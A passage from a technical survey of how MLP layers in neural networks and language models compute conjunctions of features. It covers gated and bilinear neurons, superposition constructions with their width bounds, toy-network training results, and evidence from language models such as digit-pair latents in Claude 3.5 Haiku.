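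Smooth neurons have second derivatives everywhere, but the sign at a particular input can be the opposite of the interaction term's sign. The second derivative of GELU is $\phi(z)(2 - z^2)$, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density, and it is negative when $z$ is above about 1.41. For an AND neuron with both read-in weights equal to 2 and a bias of −2, the interaction term is +1.91, but the mixed second derivative with respect to the two features is −0.43 when both are present. A researcher who looked only at that derivative would conclude that the features partly suppress each other.

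### Gated neurons

Most current open models use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream. *Prox* (2026) calls SwiGLU the most widely adopted gated variant and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among its users. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. A SwiGLU neuron has two read-in vectors, $g$ and $u$, and its activation is

$$\text{Swish}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

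where $x$ is now the whole stream vector. If the gate vector $g$ reads only feature A and the linear vector $u$ reads only feature B, the activation is zero unless both are present. With both at strength 1 and weights of 1, it is 0.73. The neuron needs no bias to compute an AND.

Swish is nearly linear for large positive inputs, so in that range a gated neuron approximately multiplies the two feature strengths. With a gate weight of 5 and a write-out weight of 1/5, the output is 0.99 when both features have strength 1. When both have strength 0.6, the output is 0.34, compared with 0.36 for the exact product. If only one feature is present, at strength 2, the output is 0, whereas the ReLU neuron would fully activate.

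*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) provides evidence that trained SwiGLU models depend on this nearly linear region, but that a model can learn to do without it. Suppressing the region in trained models made them worse at both sizes tested. Models trained from the start with a gate that falls back toward zero for large inputs had training curves that closely matched those of standard SwiGLU models.

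The second derivative is also more informative for a gated neuron than for a ReLU neuron. Let $\alpha$ be the gate's weight on feature 1, $\beta$ the linear reading's weight on feature 2, and $c$ the write-out weight. The second derivative is $c\,\alpha\,\beta\,\text{Swish}'(\alpha f_1)$, which is close to $c\,\alpha\,\beta$ when $\alpha f_1$ is large, so it is clearly nonzero when both features are strongly present.

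Detecting an AND requires varying two different features, though. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined how latents after an MLP depend on individual latents before it, and found that the second derivative was effectively zero for the vast majority of these dependencies. The MLP could still be computing many conjunctions, because a product $f_1 f_2$ is linear in each feature when the other is fixed. Its second derivative with respect to either feature alone is 0, but its mixed second derivative is 1.

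Gated neurons can also subtract their write-out vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a negative linear reading makes the activation negative when the gate is open. A slightly negative gate reading reverses the sign again, because Swish dips below zero there. Their example is a neuron whose gate detects that a verb should come next and whose linear and write-out vectors both represent "review". In that context, the neuron strengthens the model's prediction of "review".

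The two readings that a neuron multiplies may both be signs of the same property. Across 12 models, Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose gate and linear vectors were nearly perpendicular but still seemed to represent the same concept, which they call "double checking". The weights show that such a neuron multiplies two readings, but not that the readings detect two separate features.

### Bilinear layers

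A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the Swish function, so each neuron computes an exact product of two readings. Its output along any chosen direction is

$$F = \sum_j c_j\,(g_j \cdot x)(u_j \cdot x) = x^\top Q\,x, \qquad Q = \sum_j c_j\,g_j u_j^\top$$

If features 1 and 2 have directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, the coefficient on $f_1 f_2$ is $d_1^\top Q\,d_2 + d_2^\top Q\,d_1$. It equals both the mixed second derivative and the interaction term for features going from 0 to 1, and it is the same for every input. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) uses this property to read interactions directly from the weights. The method still needs feature directions, which come from SAEs in the paper's language models.

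In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one output latent responds to negations such as "not". Input latents that promote negative words interact strongly with latents for negation words, but neither kind has much effect alone. The output latent therefore resembles an AND of the two, and it shifts the model's predictions toward positive words.

The structure of $Q$ supports this interpretation. Any such matrix computes a sum of squared projections of the input, each weighted by an eigenvalue. For a pure product $xy$, the two eigenvalues are +1/2 and −1/2, which matches the rotated-coordinate identity from the previous section. The matrix for the negation latent had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which are also nearly equal and opposite. An approximation using only these two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's actual activation. The researchers describe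 the circuit as cherry-picked, so it shows that the method can find an AND but not how common ANDs are.

The quality of the SAE also matters. In a larger bilinear model, with each SAE latent approximated by two eigenvectors, training the SAE sixteen times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but lowered reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. Exactly computed interactions can therefore be misleading when the features are poorly estimated, even if the SAE reconstructs activations almost as well as a better one.

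Bilinear layers cost little in accuracy in the reported tests. In Shazeer's comparison at equal size and computation, the log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 1.677 for ReLU, 1.648 for bilinear layers and 1.636 for SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues compared the losses of six-layer models with about 30 million parameters:

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReLU-gated | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
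| Same number of passes over the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's final loss. The two models tied when trained for the same amount of time, but the researchers note that a more efficient implementation could change that.

They also converted an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, TinyLlama, by gradually removing the curve from its Swish function during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained further without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. These tests do not show how much worse the change would make models of the size companies now deploy.

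Without biases, a bilinear layer can represent only products and squares of features. Adding a bias to each reading also allows linear and constant terms. For example, $x(1 - y)$ computes "A and not B". Pearce and colleagues say that biases make all binary gates possible in theory, but that training often fails to use them.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) builds AND gates directly into the MLP. Each reading passes through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, so an unusually strong feature cannot produce an oversized output. The neurons then compute either $AB$ (A and B) or $A(1 - B)$ (A and not B). A model with 125 million parameters matched the perplexity of a GELU model, though it did slightly worse on grammar. During training, most neurons beyond the first layer drifted from using two features toward using one as a loose gate, so building in AND gates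 does not ensure that the trained model computes many conjunctions. Training also failed when every neuron in the layer had this form, so the working version kept some GELU neurons.

### One neuron for each pair

A layer can compute the AND of every pair of features by assigning one neuron to each pair. For $m$ features this takes $m(m-1)/2$ neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features and almost 50 million for 10,000. The ReLU layers in Shazeer's experiments had 3,072 neurons, enough to cover every pair for at most 78 features.

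This limit also applies to gated and bilinear neurons. Whatever the nonlinearity, each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its neurons, so $n$ neurons can produce at most $n$ linearly independent functions. The ANDs of different pairs are linearly independent because an input with exactly two features present activates only one AND. A layer that computes all of them exactly therefore needs at least one neuron per pair, even if no more than two features ever occur together. To compute more ANDs than it has neurons, a layer has to share neurons among many pairs and compute the ANDs approximately, with small errors.

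## Computing many conjunctions with few neurons

When a layer shares neurons among many conjunctions, and each conjunction draws on many neurons, it performs computation in superposition. Hänni and colleagues study it through the Universal-AND problem, which asks one layer for all pairwise ANDs at once:

- The input is a vector $b$ of $m$ Boolean features, at most $s$ of which are 1.
- The layer has $n$ neurons with activations $a(b) = \text{ReLU}(Wb + \beta)$.
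- For every pair $i, j$ there must be a fixed vector $r_{ij}$ and a constant $c_{ij}$ such that, on every permitted input,

$$|\,r_{ij} \cdot a(b) + c_{ij} - b_i b_j\,| < \varepsilon$$

The readout is linear, so all the nonlinearity must come from the neurons. A later layer could use any of these ANDs by including $r_{ij}$ in its input weights. The error bound holds for every input and every pair, not just on average. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, thresholding the readout at 1/2 recovers every AND exactly.

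### Neurons that read random subsets

In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron $k$ adds up a random subset $S_k$ of the features and subtracts 1:

$$a_k = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l \in S_k} b_l - 1\Big)$$

The neuron is active when any two or more features in its subset are present. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both $i$ and $j$ reads out the AND of $i$ and $j$. Each of these neurons also responds to other pairs, but those pairs differ from neuron to neuron, so each contributes little to the average.

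For example, a layer might have 20,000 neurons to compute the conjunctions of 1,000 features, which form 499,500 pairs. If each feature is in each neuron's subset with probability $p = 0.05$, a subset contains about 50 features, and about $20{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 50$ neurons have both features of a given pair $i, j$ in their subsets. When only $i$ and $j$ are present, all of these neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$, so the reading is 1. When only $i$ and a third feature are present, one of these neurons is active only if its subset also includes the third feature. On average, 5% of them do, so the reading is about 0.05 instead of 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 across choices of the three features.

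The errors grow as more features are present. Here are the average readings for the pair $i, j$, with the interaction term $I$ computed while the other features stay on:

| Other features present | $i$ and $j$ | Only one of them | Neither | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
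| 20 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

When $s$ features are on, including only one of the pair, the error is $(s-1)p$ on average. With 20 others present, a single member of the pair produces the reading that the full pair should produce. In the last column, $I = (1-p)^t$ when $t$ other features are present, which is the fraction of serving neurons whose subsets contain none of the others. Any serving neuron that reads one of the others is already at or above its threshold, so it just adds $i$ and $j$ and contributes nothing to the interaction.

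These are averages, but the problem requires a bound that holds for every pair. The example has about 500 million combinations of a pair and a third feature, so some readings will exceed 0.3 by chance even when only two features are present.

A smaller $p$ lowers the average error but leaves fewer neurons per pair to average over, and this trade-off determines how many neurons are needed. If each pair needs $c = np^2$ neurons, then $p = \sqrt{c/n}$, and the average error is $(s-1)\sqrt{c/n}$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many neurons. In the example, 80,000 neurons with $p = 0.025$ would still give 50 neurons per pair and reduce the typical error from 0.05 to 0.025. The number of features, $m$, matters only through $c$, which has to grow, though only slowly, with $m$ so that no pair does much worse than average by chance.

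### Why the features must be sparse

Better readouts could not rescue this design if all features were free to occur together. Suppose any of the $2^m$ inputs is possible and consider them equally likely. The AND of $i$ and $j$ contains the component $(b_i - \tfrac12)(b_j - \tfrac12)$, and the remainder is a sum of separate terms for $i$ and $j$. These components have variance 1/16 and are uncorrelated across pairs. With $N$ pairs, $n$ neurons can account for at most $n$ of the $N$ independent components, so the squared errors total at least $(N-n)/16$. The bound permits at most $N\varepsilon^2$, which gives

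$$n \geq (1 - 16\varepsilon^2)\,N$$

For 1,000 features and an error of 0.1, that is about 420,000 neurons, close to one per pair of features. The argument works for any nonlinearity, but it doesn't apply when the features are sparse, because sparsity rules out nearly all of the $2^m$ inputs.

Adler and Shavit (2024) mention in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing pairwise ANDs in one layer with even slightly fewer neurons than ANDs, without assuming sparsity, would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. This conjecture is a standard assumption about how fast algorithms can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection.

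### The proved widths

Hänni and colleagues prove that when each feature has its own input coordinate and $s$ is fixed, a width of order $\log^8 m / \varepsilon^2$ is enough. The number of pairs grows like $m^2$, so for very large $m$ the layer needs far fewer neurons than there are pairs. At realistic sizes, however, the logarithmic factor is too large for the theorem to give a useful estimate. Shi and colleagues calculate that $\log_2^8 m$ is about 25 billion for a million features. Dividing by $\varepsilon^2$ with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives 2.5 trillion, more than the 500 billion pairs. The worked example needs far fewer neurons because it only requires typical errors to be small.

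In a language model, the features entering an MLP layer are in superposition. For this case, a theorem by Hänni and colleagues gives a width of $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2)$, where the tilde omits powers of $\log m$. Their abstract and a figure caption instead give $\tilde{O}(m^{2/3})$ for the same task. Shi and colleagues quote the square root, as in the theorem. For a million features, ignoring logarithms and $\varepsilon$, the two expressions give 1,000 and 10,000 neurons.

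The statements do not contradict each other, since both are upper bounds and the smaller one implies the larger. A rough calculation shows how the exponent 2/3 can arise. In the subset design, a neuron reads about $pm$ features by adding their directions. If the directions are random in $n$ dimensions, a feature outside the subset overlaps with each of them by about $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$, and these overlaps together leak about $\sqrt{pm/n}$ into the neuron. With $p$ near $1/\sqrt{n}$, the leak is small only if $n$ is well above $m^{2/3}$. This estimate does not refute the square-root theorem, because it assumes random feature directions, while under the square-root theorem, the designer can choose them.

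### Layers with random weights

A dense layer avoids the leak because no neuron has to exclude any feature. Hänni and colleagues show that a layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases solves the Universal-AND problem with high probability. The readout for $i$ and $j$ gives a neuron a positive coefficient if its weights on $i$ and $j$ have the same sign, and a negative coefficient if they have opposite signs.

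When $j$ is absent, its weights don't affect the activations, so the signs in the readout are effectively random and the contributions cancel on average. The same happens when $i$ is absent. When only $i$ and $j$ are present, neurons whose weights for the two have the same sign have an average activation of 0.80, in units of the weights' standard deviation, while those with opposite signs average 0.33. Rescaling the difference gives a reading of 1. Random variation leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, again ignoring logarithms.

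This version also works for superposed inputs, and the number of features $m$ can be as large as any fixed power of the number of neurons $n$. For example, a layer with $n$ neurons could make the ANDs of $n^3$ features readable if $n$ is large enough. Its width would then be $m^{1/3}$, which grows more slowly than either $m^{2/3}$ or $m^{1/2}$.

This result weakens the case for using linear classifiers to show that a model uses a feature. If a random layer makes every AND readable, a classifier that finds "A and B" in a trained layer may have found a by-product that no later layer uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why linear classifiers can read arbitrary XORs of features from language models, as Sam Marks found. They caution that SAE latents may also be unused by-products.

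### Feeding conjunctions into later layers

Most useful computations take several steps, so each layer's output has to be accurate enough for the next layer to use. Linear separability, the usual standard for a readable feature, is too weak to guarantee this. It requires only that some linear function of the output be higher on every input with the feature than on every input without it, and the gap can be arbitrarily small.

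Suppose the activations $(x, y)$ can lie anywhere in the square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1, with feature A present when $x > 0$ and feature B present when $y > 0$. Each feature is linearly separable. To read off their AND with an error below 0.1, the readout must be under 0.1 at $(-0.001, 1)$ and over 0.9 at $(0.001, 1)$. This requires a slope of at least 400, and the required slope grows without limit for points closer to the boundary. An MLP layer with finite weights has a maximum slope, so it cannot compute the AND this accurately over the whole square.

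Hänni and colleagues state a stronger conclusion, that no MLP layer makes the AND even linearly separable, and Shi and colleagues repeat it. Their example does not support it. Three ReLU neurons can compute

$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) - \text{ReLU}(x - y) = \min(x, y)$$

which is positive exactly when both features are present. What the example rules out is an AND with a guaranteed margin, and later layers need that margin. This is why the Universal-AND problem asks for readings within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1.

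Even with that standard, small errors can grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate AND layers with layers that clean up the signal. The main ingredient is a pair of neurons that rounds, much like the pair that sharpens a single AND:

$$3\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac23)$$

The rounding function is 0 up to 1/3 and 1 from 2/3 onward. Rounding each feature separately would need neurons for every feature, which would defeat the purpose of using few neurons. The correction layer instead gives each feature a new code on about $\sqrt{n/s}$ random neurons, with random signs, which is about 50 neurons when there are $n = 10{,}000$ neurons and $s = 4$ active features. It then rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. Because the codes rarely overlap, this removes most of the incoming error.

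With this method, a network can simulate a Boolean circuit that has $m$ gates at each of $L$ levels, as long as at most $s$ values are 1 at any level. The network needs $2L$ layers of width $\tilde{O}(m^{2/3}s^2)$. This is the only one of the formal theorems with the exponent 2/3. It covers fewer inputs than the single-layer results, because it allows failures on a negligible fraction of them. Shi and colleagues note that the published argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

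A single layer can also compute larger conjunctions. To detect three features together, each neuron subtracts 2 instead of 1 and reads a larger subset of features, so that enough neurons read any given triple. Every small Boolean circuit is a weighted sum of ANDs of different sizes, so one layer can in principle compute it. But the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the circuit's depth, so deep circuits need several layers.

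### A limit set by the number of parameters

Random weights can make all ANDs readable because the task is always the same. A trained model usually needs particular conjunctions, each connected to a particular output, and its weights have to encode which ones. Adler and Shavit use this requirement to derive a lower bound on network size. They consider all ordered lists of $q$ pairwise ANDs and ask how large a network must be to compute any such list when only its parameters can change.

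The proof for a network that makes no mistakes is a counting argument. With 1,000 features, there are about $2^{18{,}900}$ ordered lists of 1,000 different pairs. Each list needs different parameters, so the parameters must hold at least about 18,900 bits. At 8 bits each, that is roughly 2,400 parameters, enough to fill a 49-by-49 weight matrix. In general, the parameters need on the order of $q \log q$ bits. If the network has a fixed number of square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per parameter, its width must be at least of order $\sqrt{q \log q}$. These growth rates stay the same if the network may make errors on a fixed fraction of test inputs, though the proof is longer.

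Equivalently, a network with $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ such features. It can represent many more, because $n$ dimensions can hold a number of features that grows exponentially with $n$, as long as few are active at once.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit. A network with $O(\sqrt{q}\,\log q)$ neurons and a fixed number of layers can compute any list of $q$ ANDs without error, while both its inputs and its outputs are in superposition. The basic version assumes that only a small, fixed number of features are active. Allowing $s$ active features multiplies the number of neurons needed by up to about $s\,2^s \log m$.

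Adler and Shavit's design depends on how many outputs each input affects. When every input affects at most $q^{1/4}$ outputs, each AND gets its own random set of neurons, which they call a computational channel. The network copies both inputs of the AND to every neuron in the channel, and each neuron subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Channels overlap, but any two share few neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead assign random neurons to each input and compute each AND on the neurons its two inputs share. Inputs that affect many outputs would cause too much interference between channels, so Adler and Shavit use other techniques for them.

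The lower bound is compatible with the narrow layers of Hänni and colleagues, even though $\sqrt{q}$ is far more than $\sqrt{m}$ when a layer computes all pairs of $m$ features. All pairs amount to $q \approx m^2/2$ ANDs, so $\sqrt{q}$ is about $0.7m$. But computing all pairs is a single task, and a network built for it does not have to store a choice among tasks. Hänni and colleagues also leave the readout vectors out of the neuron count. In the example with 1,000 features, these vectors contain about 25 million nonzero entries, 50 for each pair. If a later layer has to select particular ANDs and combine them, those selections take up parameters, so the number of weights limits the network more than the number of neurons does.

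### What small networks learn on the Universal-AND problem

These proofs don't show that training finds such solutions. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the Universal-AND problem to see what they would learn. The main setup had 100 input features, with exactly three active at a time, and 1,000 hidden neurons for 4,950 pairs. Each feature had its own input coordinate, and a trained linear readout produced one output per ordered pair. Because most pairs are absent on any input, Newgas weighted the squared-error loss to give equal importance to cases with neither, one or both members present.

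The networks solved the task, but not with sparse subsets. Every neuron read every feature, using one of only two weights. Representative values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, in no discernible pattern. For any pair $i, j$, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. With a bias of 0.05 and no other features present, their activations are:

| Class | Weights on $i$, $j$ | Share of neurons | Neither | Only $i$ | Only $j$ | Both | $I$ |
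|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B1 | 0.1, −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| B2 | −0.25, 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.10 |
| C | −0.25, −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.05 |

If $A$, $B1$, $B2$ and $C$ are the average activations of their classes, then $4(A + C - B1 - B2)$ is 1 when both features are present and 0 in the other three cases.

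The last column shows that the whole interaction term, and therefore the conjunction, comes from neurons that one or both features switch off. Neurons in class A respond most strongly to the pair, but they only add the two features and contribute nothing to the interaction term. A researcher who looked for the AND by picking the neurons most active when both features are present would therefore pick class A.

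Other truth tables need only a different readout. XOR, for example, can be read from the same four classes, but its coefficients are as large as 13.3 instead of 4, so interference from other features affects it more.

Newgas gives an approximate argument for why training favors the dense solution. Each neuron is noisier than in the sparse design, because every active feature affects it, but each AND can average over all the neurons instead of a small group. The variance of the error is then proportional to $s^2/n$, compared with $s/\sqrt{n}$ (ignoring logarithms) in the sparse construction. Quadrupling the number of neurons cuts the variance to a quarter in the dense solution but only to about half in the sparse one. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, also favors spreading the work over many neurons. The networks did not assign one neuron to each pair even when they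 had enough neurons for it.

Sparsity also mattered in training. When about ten or more of the 100 features were active, some networks did not learn the AND, especially those with no more neurons than inputs. Some produced roughly $0.4(b_i + b_j)$, which has no interaction term. Others left the hidden weights near their random starting values and relied on the readout.

It is less clear how much training the hidden layer helped. When Newgas froze that layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout showed a similar pattern, and the loss was worse by only a constant factor. The results therefore support the theory of random layers at least as much as the idea that training discovers a special circuit. Newgas does not expect the two-valued weights to appear outside toy models.

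### Learning a particular list of ANDs

A network that needs to compute only some of the pairs can benefit from organizing its neurons around those pairs. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks to evaluate formulas such as "(3 and 11) or (9 and 13) or …". In their main example, the formula had eight ANDs, each of the 16 inputs appeared in exactly one of them, and the hidden layer had 16 neurons.

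The trained weights resembled the computational channels. Inputs 3 and 11 had positive weights on the same six neurons, which had negative biases and increased the output. Inputs 9 and 13 shared four neurons, two of which were among those six. A wrong pair, such as 3 and 4, shared only two neurons, so it produced a weaker signal.

Other neurons reduced the output, which helped reject wrong pairs. The two inputs in a correct pair tended to have weights of opposite sign on these neurons, so they canceled when both were present. Inputs 3 and 4, a wrong pair, both had positive weights on one such neuron, so it lowered the output when they occurred together.

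The pairing was so regular that Adler and colleagues could usually recover the entire formula from the hidden weights. They took the absolute values of the weights and matched each input with the input whose weights correlated most closely with its own. This worked almost perfectly when the network had enough training data to learn the formula well.

These networks share neurons between ANDs, even though the main example has twice as many neurons as ANDs and could have used a separate neuron for each. The example therefore does not show that the networks compute more ANDs than they have neurons. Adler and colleagues suggest that training arrives at shared codes because there are many more of them than codes with a separate neuron for each AND.

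In their larger experiments, with 32 inputs and ANDs of four features each, they tried hidden layers of 16, 32 and 64 neurons and gradually added ANDs to the formula. At all three sizes, training errors began to appear once the formula had as many ANDs as the layer had neurons. The theoretical constructions allow much more compression, but only for large networks and with weights that training may not find.

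### The dispute over compressed computation

Other experiments tried to show directly that a trained network computes more functions than it has neurons. The task was to apply a ReLU to each feature separately. This involves no ANDs, but it raises the same question of whether functions can share neurons. Shi and colleagues describe how the evidence changed. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50. They concluded that the trained network computed more than 50 nonlinear functions.

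Bhagat and colleagues found another explanation. The network received its features through a random embedding and had a residual connection from input to output. The embedding directions overlapped slightly, so the residual connection mixed the features. Training this network is mathematically equivalent to training a plain MLP on the target

$$\text{ReLU}(f) + Mf$$

where the matrix $M$ records the overlaps. The extra term $Mf$ is linear, and a network can lower its loss by fitting part of it without computing any additional ReLUs. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the advantage over the simple baseline disappeared, even in a network that had first trained with the mixing. Their results come from single training runs, and they do not fully explain how the network exploited the mixing.

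The objection undermines using a low loss to infer how many functions a network computes. It does not affect the mathematical constructions, which have error bounds. It also does not apply directly to Newgas's network, which had no residual connection and was trained to output the AND itself. Newgas's evidence for sharing comes from the weights, not from comparing losses.

A later experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, also described by Shi and colleagues, suggests that the choice of loss matters. They removed the residual connection and trained on the clean ReLU target. With squared error, the network again handled half the features and ignored the rest, but with higher powers of the error, it spread the errors almost evenly over all features. Higher powers give more weight to large errors. One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 0.5 under squared error, but as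 much as sixteen under the fourth power. The Universal-AND problem puts even more emphasis on large errors, because it limits the largest one.

Under the fourth-power loss, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. To test whether these groups of neurons worked as codes, the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons. In every pair they tried, the strongest output switched to the second feature. This is good evidence that a trained network can compute in superposition on a clean target, but its accuracy was limited because the outputs rose only about 0.81 for every 1 they should have risen.

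## Do trained language models compute conjunctions in their MLPs?

Toy networks learn ANDs because their training targets are built from ANDs. Language models are trained only to predict text, so whether their MLP layers compute conjunctions has to be tested. Convincing evidence would show that the model represents two features separately before a layer, that the layer's output contains something neither feature produces alone, and that later layers use it. Most studies establish only some of these three points.

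### Digit pairs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The strongest candidates are the pair latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as those that activate when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9. Ameisen and colleagues plotted each latent's activation over all 10,000 addition problems in a 100-by-100 grid called an operand plot. A latent for a property of one number appears as stripes, one for the size of the sum as a diagonal band, and one for a pair of last digits as a lattice of points.

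A latent that responds only to 6 and 9 together is active at 100 of the 10,000 points. If either digit were enough to activate it, it would be active at 1,900 points, which would appear on the plot as ten columns crossing ten rows.

The model needs some step of this kind, because no sum of separate contributions from the two digits can give the last digit of the answer. Let $D(a, b)$ be the model's score for "the answer ends in 0" minus its score for "the answer ends in 5". If the digits contribute additively, then

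$$D(0,0) + D(5,5) = D(0,5) + D(5,0)$$

But 0+0 and 5+5 both end in 0, so the left side must be positive, while 0+5 and 5+0 end in 5, so the right side must be negative.

Ameisen and colleagues use the same identity, which they call the parallelogram constraint, to explain why the model needs pair latents as an intermediate step. A latent's pre-activation is a weighted sum, so if it reads the two digits directly, their contributions add. If one latent were active for both 1+4 and 2+3, its pre-activations for 1+3 and 2+4 would have the same total as for those two pairs, so at least one of them would also exceed the threshold. A single step therefore cannot produce a latent for "the digits sum to 5". It can produce a latent for one pair, and a later latent can then combine the latents for several pairs with the same sum. Order also matters, because a latent active for both 6+9 and 9+6 would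 have to be active for 6+6 or 9+9 too.

The connections between latents fit this account. The researchers took the latents active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums and computed the weights between them, which are the same for every prompt. Latents for single numbers fed pair latents, which fed latents for the sum.

Interventions show that the model itself uses the directions the pair latents write. Multiplying the activations of the 6-and-9 latents by −1 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as expected if the model still computed the sum's rough size but not its last digit. The path for rough size has its own pair latents. Suppressing the latents for the approximate size of either number weakened that path but did not affect the last-digit path.

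It is less certain that the model's neurons compute the AND in the same way. The pair latent responds sharply because of its own threshold, which is part of the transcoder. As with SAEs, the sparsity penalty also favors one pair latent over two separate ones. A cross-layer transcoder can merge a chain of steps into one latent. On a prompt about Copenhagen, for example, single-layer transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version reduced to latents in layer 1. A pair latent assigned to one layer may therefore represent a computation spread across several MLP layers.

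Individual neurons provide better evidence for the latents that represent single numbers and sums than for the pair latents between them. Ameisen and colleagues match the number and sum latents to neurons that Nikankin and colleagues had found earlier, but present the pair latents as an additional finding. A direct check would record the real MLP outputs for addition problems with both digits of the pair, one digit and neither, and compute the interaction term along the pair latent's output direction.

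### Interactions at neurons in a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for interactions at the neurons themselves. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple parts called subcomponents. Their training method favors subcomponents few of which are needed on any given input. Removing the others should change the output little, even in the most damaging combination an adversary can find.

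In the matrix that feeds the MLP neurons, subcomponent $c$ reads one direction $V_c$ from the residual stream and adds to neuron $i$ with weight $U_{ic}$. The pre-activation of neuron $i$ is then approximately

$$\sum_c U_{ic}\,a_c, \qquad a_c = V_c \cdot x$$

Any conjunction of subcomponents has to arise in the nonlinearity that follows. There are a few thousand neurons, and each takes input from many subcomponents, so the interactions could be impossible to disentangle. Appendix B.11 of the paper is a first attempt to measure whether they are.

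Each subcomponent has a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on each token, which estimates how much the model needs it there. Writing $m_c = |g_c a_c|$ for the size of its needed activation, the interaction matrix is

$$I_{c,c'} = \frac{\sum_i |U_{ic}|\,|U_{ic'}|}{\sum_i |U_{ic}|^2} \times \frac{\sum_t m_c(t)\,m_{c'}(t)}{\sum_t m_c(t)^2}$$

where $t$ runs over tokens. The first factor measures how far the two subcomponents feed the same neurons, and the second measures how far they are active on the same tokens. Every subcomponent scores 1 with itself. The matrix is not symmetric, because a strong subcomponent can determine how a neuron responds to a weak one without the reverse being true.

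In layer 0, most entries were far below 1. Many of the large ones were either between subcomponents that the researchers' clustering method had already assigned to the same larger component, or involved a small number of subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. The other three layers showed the same pattern, but layer 1 had particularly many interactions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect this is partly because that layer was decomposed poorly.

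They also give a theoretical reason to expect few interactions. If one MLP layer both recalls which city the Eiffel Tower is in and does arithmetic on months, any nonlinear interaction between the two computations would introduce errors, so training should keep the two separate.

$I_{c,c'}$ measures the opportunity for two subcomponents to interact and is distinct from the interaction term, although both use the letter $I$. It can be large when there is no conjunction and small when there is one. The table gives three cases in which each subcomponent has strength 1 whenever it is active, and both feed ReLU neurons with equal weights.

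| Case | Same neurons? | $I_{c,c'}$ | Interaction term at the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always active together, bias 0 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Each active on 1% of tokens, independently, bias −1 | Yes | 0.01 | 1 |
| Always active together | No | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the neurons just add their inputs. In the second, they compute a perfect AND, but the matrix entry is tiny because the two subcomponents rarely occur together. Mostly small entries suggest that an MLP's computation divides into manageable pieces, but conjunctions of rare features could still be common. The subcomponents that interact with almost everything may not be conjunctions in any useful sense, because one that is active on nearly every token acts much like a bias.

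Bushnaq and colleagues call the matrix "a crude and imprecise measure" and note that it does not show whether an interaction affects the model's output. They say they do not yet know whether their method will make these nonlinear interactions interpretable.

### How much a linear map explains

Earlier experiments on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, tested how well an MLP could be imitated without any conjunctions. They used SAEs trained on the residual stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output, and predicted the output latents from the input latents with either a linear map or a small network with a hidden ReLU layer. The nonlinear predictor had lower error overall, but for most latents the difference was very small. The latents with the largest differences were mainly unusual ones with very high activations, often on the first few tokens of a text or on its first period or line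 break.

One output latent in layer 1 was roughly 0.26 times a latent for "former", plus 0.23 times a latent for "old", plus 0.10 times a latent for "young". This sum resembles an OR, and the cases that would distinguish the two never occur because one token cannot be both "old" and "young". Another output latent was 0.68 times a latent for "said", minus 0.21 times a latent for "said" after a quotation. Its interaction term is zero, even though it resembles "A and not B". Subtraction is enough because the second latent is active only on a subset of the tokens that activate the first.

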